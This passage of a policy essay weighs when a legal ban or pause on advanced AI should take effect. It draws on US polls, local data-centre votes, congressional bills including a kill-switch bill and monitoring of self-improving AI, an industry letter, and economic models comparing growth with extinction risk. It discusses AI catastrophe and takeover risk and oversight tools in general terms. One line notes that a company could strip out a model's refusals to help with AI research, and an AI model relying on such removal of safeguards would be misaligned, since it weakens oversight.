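Another poll used a trigger close to AGI. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a survey of 1,509 US adults in July and August 2025, 67% favoured a temporary pause on AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks" until stronger regulations are in place, and 16% opposed it. Total support was close to that in the *AI Principles* survey six months later, where 69% of likely voters backed a prohibition on superintelligence. Strong support was lower for the pause (36%) than for the prohibition (45%). This might mean that people care less about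 an earlier trigger, but it might equally reflect the different dates, populations and answer options. Verasight also began its question by telling people that "some experts" had proposed the pause, which lends it some authority.

In a Data for Progress poll, 68% of voters supported a package combining a pause with a superintelligence ban, and only 25% opposed it, Common Dreams reported. The ban by itself gets about the same support in other polls. If voters strongly disliked the pause, adding it to the ban should have lowered support.

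None of these questions mentions automated AI research or self-improving AI, the trigger that Khanna and Casar now favour. Most people have probably never thought about it, so the results of the first polls on it will depend heavily on how pollsters explain it.

### How much the pollster matters

Comparing results from different pollsters is risky even when they ask nearly the same question. In 2026, several pollsters asked Americans whether AI is moving too fast. Their results appear in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*; Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), which covers an Economist/YouGov survey; Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026); and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which covers an AP-NORC poll.

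| Where the result appears | Published or surveyed | Share who think AI is moving too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63% |
| Tech Newsday | May 2026 | 71% |
| Gold | September 2026 | 50% |
| Fortune | October 2026 | 64% |

The answers range over 21 points, partly because the polls were taken at different times and partly because they surveyed different groups, since Gold's figure is for voters and Pew's is for all adults. Answer options also matter: Pew let people choose "about the right pace" (19%) or "not sure" (16%). A gap of two or three points between a poll on superintelligence and a poll on a pause is therefore not evidence of a difference in support unless the same firm asked both questions in the same way.

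People can also think AI is moving too fast without wanting to halt it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a digest from an advocacy group, cites a Fox News poll from December 2025 in which 80% of voters favoured going slowly. Both results are better evidence of support for pacing AI development than of support for a ban.

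### What voters choose when they have an alternative

In a June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute showed people pairs of policies and had them pick one from each. The institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) concludes that most voters want measures for the safe deployment of AI, and reject both an outright ban and having no rules at all.

| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
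| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% for standards |
| A temporary ban or no rules | 63% to 17% for the ban |

If the ban in the last two rows is the same one, as the AI Policy Institute's description suggests, support for it was 63% when the alternative was no rules and 21% when the alternative was safety standards. Changing the alternative moved support by 42 points, far more than any difference between polls about superintelligence and polls about a pause.

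This result hurts campaigners who want an early ban, because the alternative in Congress is rarely "no rules". Opponents of a ban can propose testing, audits or an off switch instead, and most voters would apparently prefer that. But the result isn't evidence that the early trigger is the problem, because no pollster seems to have asked voters to choose between standards and a ban on superintelligence, and such a ban might lose just as badly.

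The AI Policy Institute's 21% doesn't measure the same thing as the 30% in Bryson Gillette's poll who thought that superhuman AI should never be developed. People in Bryson Gillette's poll could also choose to wait until superhuman AI was safe, and another 34% did. The AI Policy Institute offered no such option in this pairing, so the nine-point gap doesn't necessarily mean that a ban on the next generation of models is less popular than a ban on superintelligence.

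None of these questions mentions what people could lose under a ban, either. A better test would be to ask people whether they would still accept a ban if their employer's software stopped improving or their pension fund lost money.

### The data-centre votes

On 3 November 2026, voters could restrict AI infrastructure through 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres on nearly every measure, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

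A limit on data centres takes effect earlier than almost any other trigger, since it applies before anyone has trained a model in the building. Such limits have also quickly become more popular. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed Americans in February and March 2026 and found 49% against new data centres in their area, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* reports that opposition among voters rose from 42% in December 2025 to 63% in a survey after the World Cup the following summer, while support fell from 33% to 27%. Opposition was 79% among people with postgraduate degrees and 37% among those with a high school degree.

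Hardly any of the opposition to data centers is about superintelligence. Capital B found that opponents talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution. In RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, 18% of people named water as their main worry, 18% energy, 14% broader environmental effects and 14% their negative view of AI itself.

The votes also have little effect on AI users. A town that rejects a data centre gives up some tax revenue and construction work, but its residents can still use chatbots, and the company can build somewhere else. The results do rule out the crude version of the claim about support, in which voters refuse any restriction on present-day AI, but they are much weaker evidence about a restriction that voters would notice in their own work.

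Some politicians are trying to join the two causes. William Lawrence, who became the Democratic nominee for a House seat in Michigan partly by campaigning on data centres, wants to pause both data centre construction and AI model development, according to Common Dreams. Winning support for the combination has been harder in Congress. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on data centres in March, some Democrats dismissed it as "China First" and "idiocy", according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*. A national moratorium raises concerns about competition with China that a town council can ignore.

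### Support in Congress

The Sanders–Casar bill faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. News reports on the launch name no Republican sponsor. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, describes the bill as a priority for progressives, who also want Democratic presidential hopefuls to take it up. So far those hopefuls have mostly proposed oversight. Cappelletti mentions Maryland Governor Wes Moore's plan to regulate AI and California Governor Gavin Newsom's order to speed up a law on independent checks of AI companies.

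Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) notes that Khanna's proposed ban on self-improving AI is only temporary, which might make it easier for a moderate to support. But the early coverage doesn't name any co-sponsors.

Other AI bills do have sponsors from both parties. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models the government considers too dangerous. Companies would have to report incidents and build the means to comply. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, would have the National Institute of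 Standards and Technology track how far AI is improving itself, according to Whitesides's office.

| Bill | Target | What it would do | Known backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar | Superintelligence, its precursors and advanced AI | Ban or pause development | An independent and a Democrat |
| Khanna | Self-improving AI | Ban it temporarily | A Democrat |
| Lieu–Moran | Models that officials consider too dangerous | Allow officials to slow them or shut them down | A Democrat and a Republican |
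| Whitesides–Harrigan | Self-improving AI | Monitor it | A Democrat and a Republican |
| Hawley | Advanced AI | Require testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day | A Republican, with co-sponsors from Connecticut and Tennessee |

The Lieu–Moran bill has Republican support even though it could apply to models that millions of people already use, so an early trigger does not necessarily drive Republicans away. The two bills on self-improving AI allow a closer comparison because they have the same target. The bill that would monitor self-improving AI has a Republican sponsor, and the one that would ban it apparently has none. Legislators seem to care more about how strong a measure is than how early it applies.

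The sample is tiny, though, and sponsorship doesn't show how other members would vote. Republicans may also avoid the Sanders–Casar bill because of its sponsors, its 20-year prison terms or the new federal department it would create. The Miami Herald reported before the midterm elections that some Republicans might support even the most progressive ideas for regulating AI.

Casar expects a narrow bill on recursive self-improvement to do better with Republicans than the one he wrote with Sanders, though no Republican has signed on to it yet. He may be right, but the reason would be that the narrow bill would forbid fewer things and create less government, not that it had a later trigger.

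Even some groups that worry about superintelligence want something milder. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call. He had already urged Trump and Xi Jinping to make an enforceable deal to end reckless competition.

President Trump is a more serious obstacle, since Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they don't leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The two remarks are compatible if he means that he accepts light rules but not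 heavy ones. Neither remark distinguishes rules that start at superintelligence from rules that start earlier. In September he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reported, so he seems unlikely to like an endpoint ban any more than an early one.

### The letter from inside the industry

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of the list from that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). Willison reports that the count later reached 1,324 and names prominent signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence.

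The full text, which Clark reproduces, begins with automated AI research. The leading companies believe they could be close to achieving it, and the signatories see a real risthat AI will then improve faster than people can understand or control. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has a way to slow all frontier AI development together.

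The signatories want the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, but they don't ask it to use them. The letter contains no threshold, date or prohibition, and somebody could sign it while hoping a slowdown will never be necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, says the tools are for use "if it ever becomes necessary", and Notebookcheck calls the request "explicitly not a stop". Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorses the letter but would go somewhat further.

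The letter is still relevant to the choice of trigger because it identifies automated AI research as the point of danger. Amodei signed it, although he had not signed the Statement on Superintelligence when that came out. For him, at least, an earlier target was no deterrent when the request was mild. Anthropic had gone further in June, when it became the first leading laboratory to call for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

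Fewer insiders have publicly backed an actual ban. Cappelletti reports that a number of current employees endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, but doesn't give a total. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, warned that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and objected to gambling on the result. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, said that a ban on developing superintelligence would be "a positive change for the foreseeable future". It is more surprising that these employees spoke up than that there were few of them, since the bill could shut down much of their employers' work.

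Company leaders also set the condition that rivals must slow down. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that some people in the technology industry objected to a compulsory pause in the United States without an international agreement. A ban with an endpoint trigger has the same problem, because a company that stopped just short of superintelligence would lose to a foreign rival that carried on. Companies may therefore care as much about how many competitors a rule binds as about where it starts.

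### Timing or loss?

There is little evidence that an earlier trigger alone greatly reduces public support for a ban. In the one poll that asked the same people about both, support for a pause was about as high as support for stopping superintelligence. Voters also backed limits on data centres, for their own reasons. Support does fall sharply when people are offered a milder alternative, and the sponsors of bills in Congress seem to divide in a similar way.

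People could plausibly turn against a ban that took away something they use, but the polls haven't tested this. A pause on more powerful systems leaves today's systems running, so people would lose only improvements that nobody has yet tried. The Sanders–Casar bill would go much further if its list of precursor characteristics covers the leading models, because businesses could no longer keep them. As Common Dreams describes the Data for Progress question, voters heard about the pause and the ban on superintelligence, but not about the possible loss of existing models. The 68% figure therefore doesn't show how they would react if the model they use at work became illegal.

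Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI, as did 48% of daily users. Overall, 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. But people who worry about AI might still object to a ban that took away the tools they use.

People may also grow more attached to AI. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that the most visible downsides of restraint will grow as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to depend on AI. Job losses and misuse could instead increase support for restraint. To limit political backlash, the paper recommends letting people keep running existing systems. This suggests that a ban with an early trigger might keep most of its support if it stops only new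 training, but could lose that support if it also outlaws today's models.

Public support also would not settle how a ban works in practice. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. But Fortune notes that respondents to the same poll had little confidence in either party to manage AI. Someone who wants AI under control may still hesitate to let the government decide which models are legal.

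## What would an earlier trigger cost the economy?

If people would object to a ban because it takes away tools they use, how strongly they object should depend on how much they would lose. An earlier trigger can cause three separate kinds of loss, and some triggers avoid one or two of them.

The most immediate cost would come from withdrawing systems already in use. A software firm that builds its products with Claude would have to hire more programmers or finish less work. If the law only stops the next generation of models, the firm keeps its tools but never gets better or cheaper ones. Research in science and medicine could also slow, and many of the people harmed, such as patients waiting for a drug, may never have used AI.

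| Trigger | Systems already in use | The next generation | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | All stay | Continues until it nears superintelligence | Loses only what superintelligence alone could discover |
| AI able to automate AI research | The leading models may have to go | Stops for general models | Keeps specialised tools, loses the best general assistants |
| Highly autonomous general agents | Agents go, unless a regulator licenses them | Agents stop improving | Keeps specialised tools and passive advisers |
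| A compute cap | Stay, if the law exempts existing models | Stops above the cap | Keeps nearly all specialised tools |
| Today's frontier models | Stay | Stops for general models | Keeps today's assistants, which stop improving |

### The overlap problem

A ban on AI that can automate AI research could be costly even though few customers do AI research, because the model that writes customers' software also writes the software for building its successor.

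Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, began as a side project by an employee, Boris Cherny. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers took it up so eagerly that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Cherny whether he was forcing them to use it. Anthropic released it to the public in May 2025. In a funding announcement, Anthropic reported that by early 2026 Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, and that eight of the ten largest American companies were Claude customers.

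Anthropic's leaders estimated in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code, including scripts and experiments, according to The Decoder. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) gives a similar figure from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. Writing code is only part of AI research, but a tool that writes most of an AI laboratory's code is at least partly automating that research.

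Suppose a bank asks Claude to speed up a program that trains a fraud detector. Claude has to find the slow steps, rewrite them, run the new version and check that the detector still works. An AI lab trying to train its next model faster would ask for much the same work. If a law bans any model that can do this work for the lab, the bank can't use such a model either.

Companies could train models to refuse to help with AI research, but most of that research consists of small tasks that look like ordinary programming. A company could also remove the refusals from the copy it uses itself.

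A rule that bans recursive self-improvement but leaves existing models legal would let a bank keep using the model it has. It would still hurt the laboratories. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Customers would also be worse off, because their tools would improve more slowly.

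### Why revenue is not the loss

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that rate it would earn $68 billion a year, about 0.06% of the world's $115 trillion output. This gives an idea of scale, but society could lose much more or much less than $68 billion a year if Claude disappeared.

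Revenue leaves out whatever a product is worth to customers beyond its price. Companies pay an average of less than $75 a month for each employee who uses Claude for work other than coding, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). If Claude saves one of those employees four hours a month, worth $50 each, the company gets $200 of work for less than $75, and Anthropic's revenue doesn't include the difference of more than $125.

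Revenue can even fall because customers are better off. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, which its customers kept. Rijo also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by 40% compared with Opus 5. If a ban had stopped new models after Opus 5, a task that now costs 60 cents would still cost a dollar. Customers would hardly notice this loss from forgoing a generation of models, because they would never have seen the lower price.

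Revenue exaggerates the loss in other ways. Anthropic had $17.5 billion of operating expenses in the quarter, much of it for chips, electricity and skilled staff that other businesses could use instead. Nolan also reports that the company has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing. A ban could ruin investors who had counted on new models to pay for those contracts, but the data centres would still exist and could run older models or do other work.

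A ban would also avoid some of the climate damage that AI causes to people who neither buy nor sell it. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) estimates that, without stronger climate policy, the extra warming from AI would cancel about a fifth of its economic gains if it resembles earlier information technology, and about a quarter if it sets off a new industrial revolution.

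### What trials and forecasts have found

Randomised trials can measure what a tool adds, but the best-known trials of coding assistants conflict. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pooled experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers who got an assistant that suggests code completed about 26% more tasks. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI allowed on some tasks chosen at random. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet they thought afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

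The tools in both trials were much weaker than the agents of late 2026, so neither result is a good guide to what a ban would take away now. METR's trial is still a good reason to distrust users' own estimates of the time they save.

The data on newer agents mostly covers usage. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. By comparing tasks with freelance job postings, it estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% over those seven months. People are evidently giving agents harder work. But a freelancer's fee is not the same as the gain from using Claude, because the user might otherwise have done the task alone in an hour, or not done it at all.

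Estimates for the whole economy differ even more. Daron Acemoğlu, a Nobel laureate who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, calculated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over by the likely saving on each. In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would raise world output by 7% over a similar period. The highest estimates come from models in which AI automates research itself and growth becomes explosive.

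*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) traces the disagreement to different assumptions about questions such as how many tasks AI can do, how fast companies adopt it and whether it speeds up invention. More data on today's tools will not settle the last question, which matters most for a ban because an earlier trigger would stop the AI that might make growth explosive.

### A case from science: designing proteins

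Specialised AI has already transformed protein design, so the field is a useful test of how much science would lose under an earlier trigger. Biologists want proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as part of a virus, since these can become drugs or diagnostic tests. In 2023 a team led from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published RFdiffusion, a model that generates new protein shapes to fit a target. The team tested designs for five targets in the laboratory, and about 19% worked, roughly a hundred times the success rate of its previous method.

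RFdiffusion, a protein-design tool, is narrow and does nothing until a scientist gives it a target. It would stay legal under a compute cap, a ban on autonomous general agents or a freeze on frontier models. Its status under the Sanders–Casar bill is less clear, because one of the bill's precursor characteristics is giving people added help in designing biological weapons. A prosecutor would have to argue that RFdiffusion could lead to superintelligence, which seems far-fetched, but a cautious university lawyer might still worry.

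A ban on general models would affect the work around such a tool, because a capable agent can help researchers read the literature, choose the target, write the analysis code and decide what to test next. It is harder to say how much sooner patients would get a drug with that help. Clinical trials take years, and if there are already more promising drugs than places in trials, faster design will mostly add to the number of drugs waiting to be tested.

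### An illustrative break-even calculation

Economists can weigh these costs against the danger by asking how much a ban would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to be worth its price. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the size of the world economy.

If a ban cost 1% of the world's $115 trillion annual output for five years, the total would be $5.75 trillion. If a catastrophe were as bad as losing 20 years of output, the loss would be $2,300 trillion. The ban would then break even if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by 0.25 percentage points ($5.75 trillion divided by $2,300 trillion), for example from 5% to 4.75%.

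A loss of 1% of world output is large, about 17 times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. But 20 years of output is a very low value for a catastrophe that kills everyone. Using the $10 million that US agencies typically place on a life, Jones (2025) finds in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that the remaining life of an average American is worth about 180 years of consumption.

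The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Cut in risk needed to break even (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| AI would have added 0.7% to output over ten years | 0.05 |
| AI would have added 7% to output over ten years | 0.5 |
| AI would have raised growth from 2% to 10% a year | 7 |
| The 1% loss continues for 20 years after the ban ends | 1.25 |
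| The catastrophe would come in 20 years, with costs and benefits discounted at 3% a year | 0.4 |
| The catastrophe is as bad as losing 180 years of output | 0.03 |
| The ban has only an even chance of working | 0.5 if it works |

The three rows on AI-driven growth assume that the ban gives up all of AI's gains while it lasts, and that the economy catches up as soon as the ban ends. At 10% growth, the five-year loss comes to about 1.4 times the world's current annual output. At that growth rate, the catastrophe would also destroy a much richer future, so 7 points is probably too high. If the economy never caught up, 7 points would be too low. Acemoğlu's and Goldman Sachs's forecasts both give around half a point or less.

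A ban could also delay new medicine, and the resulting deaths are easier than lost output to compare directly with a catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but publishes his own views, puts the number of deaths at about 60 million a year in a population of 8 billion. If better AI would have prevented 1% of them, a five-year delay would lead to 3 million more deaths, and the ban would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points to save as many people. If AI would have halved the death rate, the delay would lead to 150 million more deaths, and the ban would have to cut the risk by about 1.9 points.

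A ban that some developers evade has costs and may have no benefits. If American companies obey it and a rival abroad still reaches superintelligence on the same date, the world loses five years of American progress and is no safer. An agreement that everyone signs could also stop working early. Carlsmith notes that if algorithms keep improving at the pace one study found, a secret project with a tenth of the leaders' computation could reach the level at which the ban froze them in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Companies that complied would then keep bearing the ban's economic costs after it had stopped protecting anyone.

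Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. A 20-year ban that cost 1% of output a year would have to reduce the risk by 1 percentage point to break even, before counting any lasting damage to growth.

### Jones's model of growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks a broader question: how much risk of extinction should society accept in return for faster growth? In the simplest version of Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, people choose how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by *g* and brings a probability *δ* of killing everyone. They should stop when

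*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption was around $40,000, so *v* starts at about 6. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year with a 1% annual risk, *g*/*δ* is 10. People should therefore keep using it until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption.

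How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people, which economists describe with a number called γ. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount to their well-being, however rich they already are. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, there is a limit to how much well-being money can provide. Society should then stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

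The result is also sensitive to *δ*, the annual risk. At 2%, *g*/*δ* falls to 5, which is already below 6, so people shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones admits that both risk figures are made up.

A fuller version treats the danger as a single gamble at the start. It gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption immediately |
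|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

For anyone with a γ (the rate at which extra spending loses value) of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth hardly justifies the gamble on rapid AI progress, but longer lives do. Extra spending is worth less to people as they get richer, whereas an extra decade of life does not lose its value in this way. At least in Jones's model, curing disease is therefore a better argument for rapid AI progress than economic growth.

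Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the highest acceptable extinction risk. When Jones does so, the highest acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at a γ of 2, because extinction destroys more that people care about. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because every future generation would enjoy the longer lives.

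These percentages are a poor guide to a five-year ban because Jones compares taking the gamble with never using the AI, which would give up the whole benefit. A temporary ban gives up only the benefits of the years it lasts. This is why the example above needs a cut of 1.9 points when AI halves the death rate, while Jones's model can justify a risk of 29%. Jones also points out that waiting may be best if safety research can lower the risk in the meantime.

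Jones's 2025 paper estimates how much society should spend to reduce the danger. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year of output per person. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year for a decade is justified in most of his scenarios, even when he gives no weight to future generations. In most of the exceptions, the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. A ban that costs 1% of output is comparable to this spending only if it makes people safer.

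### Would tool-like AI keep most of the benefit?

Aguirre thinks society could ban AGI early and still get most of what it wants from AI. He argues that AI tools can revolutionise medicine, speed up science and improve education without combining high autonomy, breadth and intelligence. He also argues that people could link many tools into a larger system and stay in charge of it.

RFdiffusion supports Aguirre's view, but coding agents are good evidence against it. Much of an agent's value comes from not having to supervise it. If an agent takes 200 steps to fix a bug and a law requires a person to spend a minute approving each one, the approvals will take more than three hours, perhaps longer than fixing the bug by hand. Aguirre was writing in March 2025, before Claude Code was generally available, so he could more easily assume that customers would hardly miss autonomy.

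Carlsmith accepts that narrower or less independent systems might deliver many of the same benefits, but expects the trade-offs to be harsher than Aguirre hopes. That seems right for software and office work, but Aguirre's case is stronger for biology, where specialised models already do some of the most valuable work.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, believes an earlier trigger would cost the economy far too much. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, ITIF (2026) called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could bring medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families struggling with prices. He said the benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks remain speculative, so safety work should proceed alongside development.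 He also warned that China would keep developing AI regardless.

Castro offers no figures, and his argument mixes two of the costs, losing existing systems and forgoing future ones. The tangible benefits come from existing systems, which a freeze on new models would not affect. The benefits of future systems are predictions, just as the risks are. His argument is stronger against the bill's list of precursor characteristics, which would probably remove existing models too. The fall in the cost of a task from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 also supports his claim about affordability.

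Castro's warning about China depends on what China would do if the United States stopped. In Carlsmith's example with two countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. A country that expects its rival to race has a reason to race too. But if it expects its rival to hold back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, which few benefits would justify. Castro's objection is therefore strong against a ban that binds only American companies, and much weaker against one that both countries observe.

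### How much delay is worth buying?

Carlsmith favours restraint, with reservations. He thinks a wise and well-coordinated civilisation would spend at least several years learning how to make superintelligence safe before building it. In his view, people who admit that the world might need those years but refuse to slow down are in effect planning to die if it does need them.

He also insists that delay means more deaths. If safe superintelligence could prevent most deaths, about 0.75% of the people now alive would die for each year without it. Something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, could also destroy civilisation first, with a risk of perhaps 0.1% a year. Another year of delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. Carlsmith thinks each year of delay would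 easily lower the risk by that much for a few years, while researchers solve the simpler safety problems, but maybe not for decades.

He contrasts this with work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only people alive today and concludes that they would gain from a delay of a few years at most. That holds even if the initial risk of death from superintelligence is 99%, because the benefit of waiting depends on how fast the risk falls. A ban does not benefit people alive today if safety research makes no progress while it is in force.

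Carlsmith criticises those who would demand near-certain safety before lifting a ban, or who want one even if the risk is 1% or less. The Statement's requirement of a broad scientific consensus could amount to demanding near-certainty if scientists were still arguing long after another year of delay had stopped being worth its cost. He also worries about harms that output figures don't include, above all that enforcing a worldwide ban could concentrate power in very few hands or let authoritarian states catch up.

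*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the price that customers might pay for pacing. Here too, the main unknown is how fast safety research lowers the risk. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts at the point where AI fully automates software engineering. At full speed, the laboratory in the model takes 18 months to get from there to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the results describe a scenario, not a forecast.

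In Gan's alternative, the laboratory first puts all its computation into safety research, then follows its original development path. Because its computation doubles every six months, a laboratory that starts a year late can follow that path with an eighth of its chips instead of half. The spare chips can still be used for safety research. In the more expensive version, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is much less productive than Gan mainly assumes.

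In this version, customers get no service at all for the first two years. The loss is still only 13% of the five-year value because most of that value comes late, when the laboratory has far more chips and better models. If safety research is as productive as Gan mainly assumes, the cheapest version costs only 4.1% of the five-year value, but the laboratory would still serve no customers for the first seven and a half months.

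## Can one ban act early and keep broad support?

A ban prevents superintelligence only if a government enacts it and it works. A simple way to compare designs is to multiply the chance that a ban passes by the chance that it works once passed.

Suppose a ban with an endpoint trigger has a 30% chance of passing and a 20% chance of working if passed. Its overall chance of success is 6%. If a ban with an earlier trigger has a 10% chance of passing and a 70% chance of working if passed, its overall chance of success is 7%. These numbers are invented, and small changes to them can reverse the ranking.

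| Change to the example | Endpoint trigger | Earlier trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 7% |
| The earlier ban has an 8% chance of passing | 6% | 5.6% |
| The endpoint ban has a 25% chance of working | 7.5% | 7% |
| A failed ban does a tenth as much harm as a working ban does good | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| The earlier ban's economic cost is a tenth of the good a working ban does | 6% | 6% |

Nobody can estimate a law's chance of passing precisely enough to tell 8% from 10%, so the formula can't settle which trigger is better. It does show how much more effective an earlier ban must be to make up for its lower chance of passing. In the example, the earlier ban is a third as likely to pass, so it must be more than three times as likely to work.

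The last two rows add the harm from a failed ban and the economic costs, which the formula leaves out. A ban that passes and then fails could persuade voters that the problem is solved, or hold back careful companies while reckless ones carry on. The endpoint ban has a 24% chance of passing and then failing, against 3% for the earlier ban, so it loses much more when the comparison includes this harm. The earlier ban loses more when the comparison includes economic costs.

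A compromise can beat both alternatives without being the most likely to pass or the most likely to work. If it had a 20% chance of passing and a 40% chance of working once passed, its overall chance of success would be 8%. But raising the first chance can lower the second, since sponsors may win votes by dropping a clause that the ban needs to work.

### A late target with an early test

One compromise is to keep superintelligence as the law's stated target but have inspectors test for a precursor capability. Campaigners can still talk about superintelligence, while a company breaks the law as soon as its model can run an AI research project unaided, for example. Sanders and Casar's bill partly works this way.

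Hernández defends this approach in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* by pointing to existing laws that penalise dangerous conditions before they cause harm. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even without a deliberate breach. In the United States, exporting restricted software without a licence is an offence whatever the exporter intended.

In Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), Schlangen objects to the same feature of the bill, complaining that it bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That is a poor argument against acting early on an irreversible danger, but a better one against the bill's list of six characteristics, some of which are only loosely connected to superintelligence. A law that tested only for automated AI research would be easier to defend.

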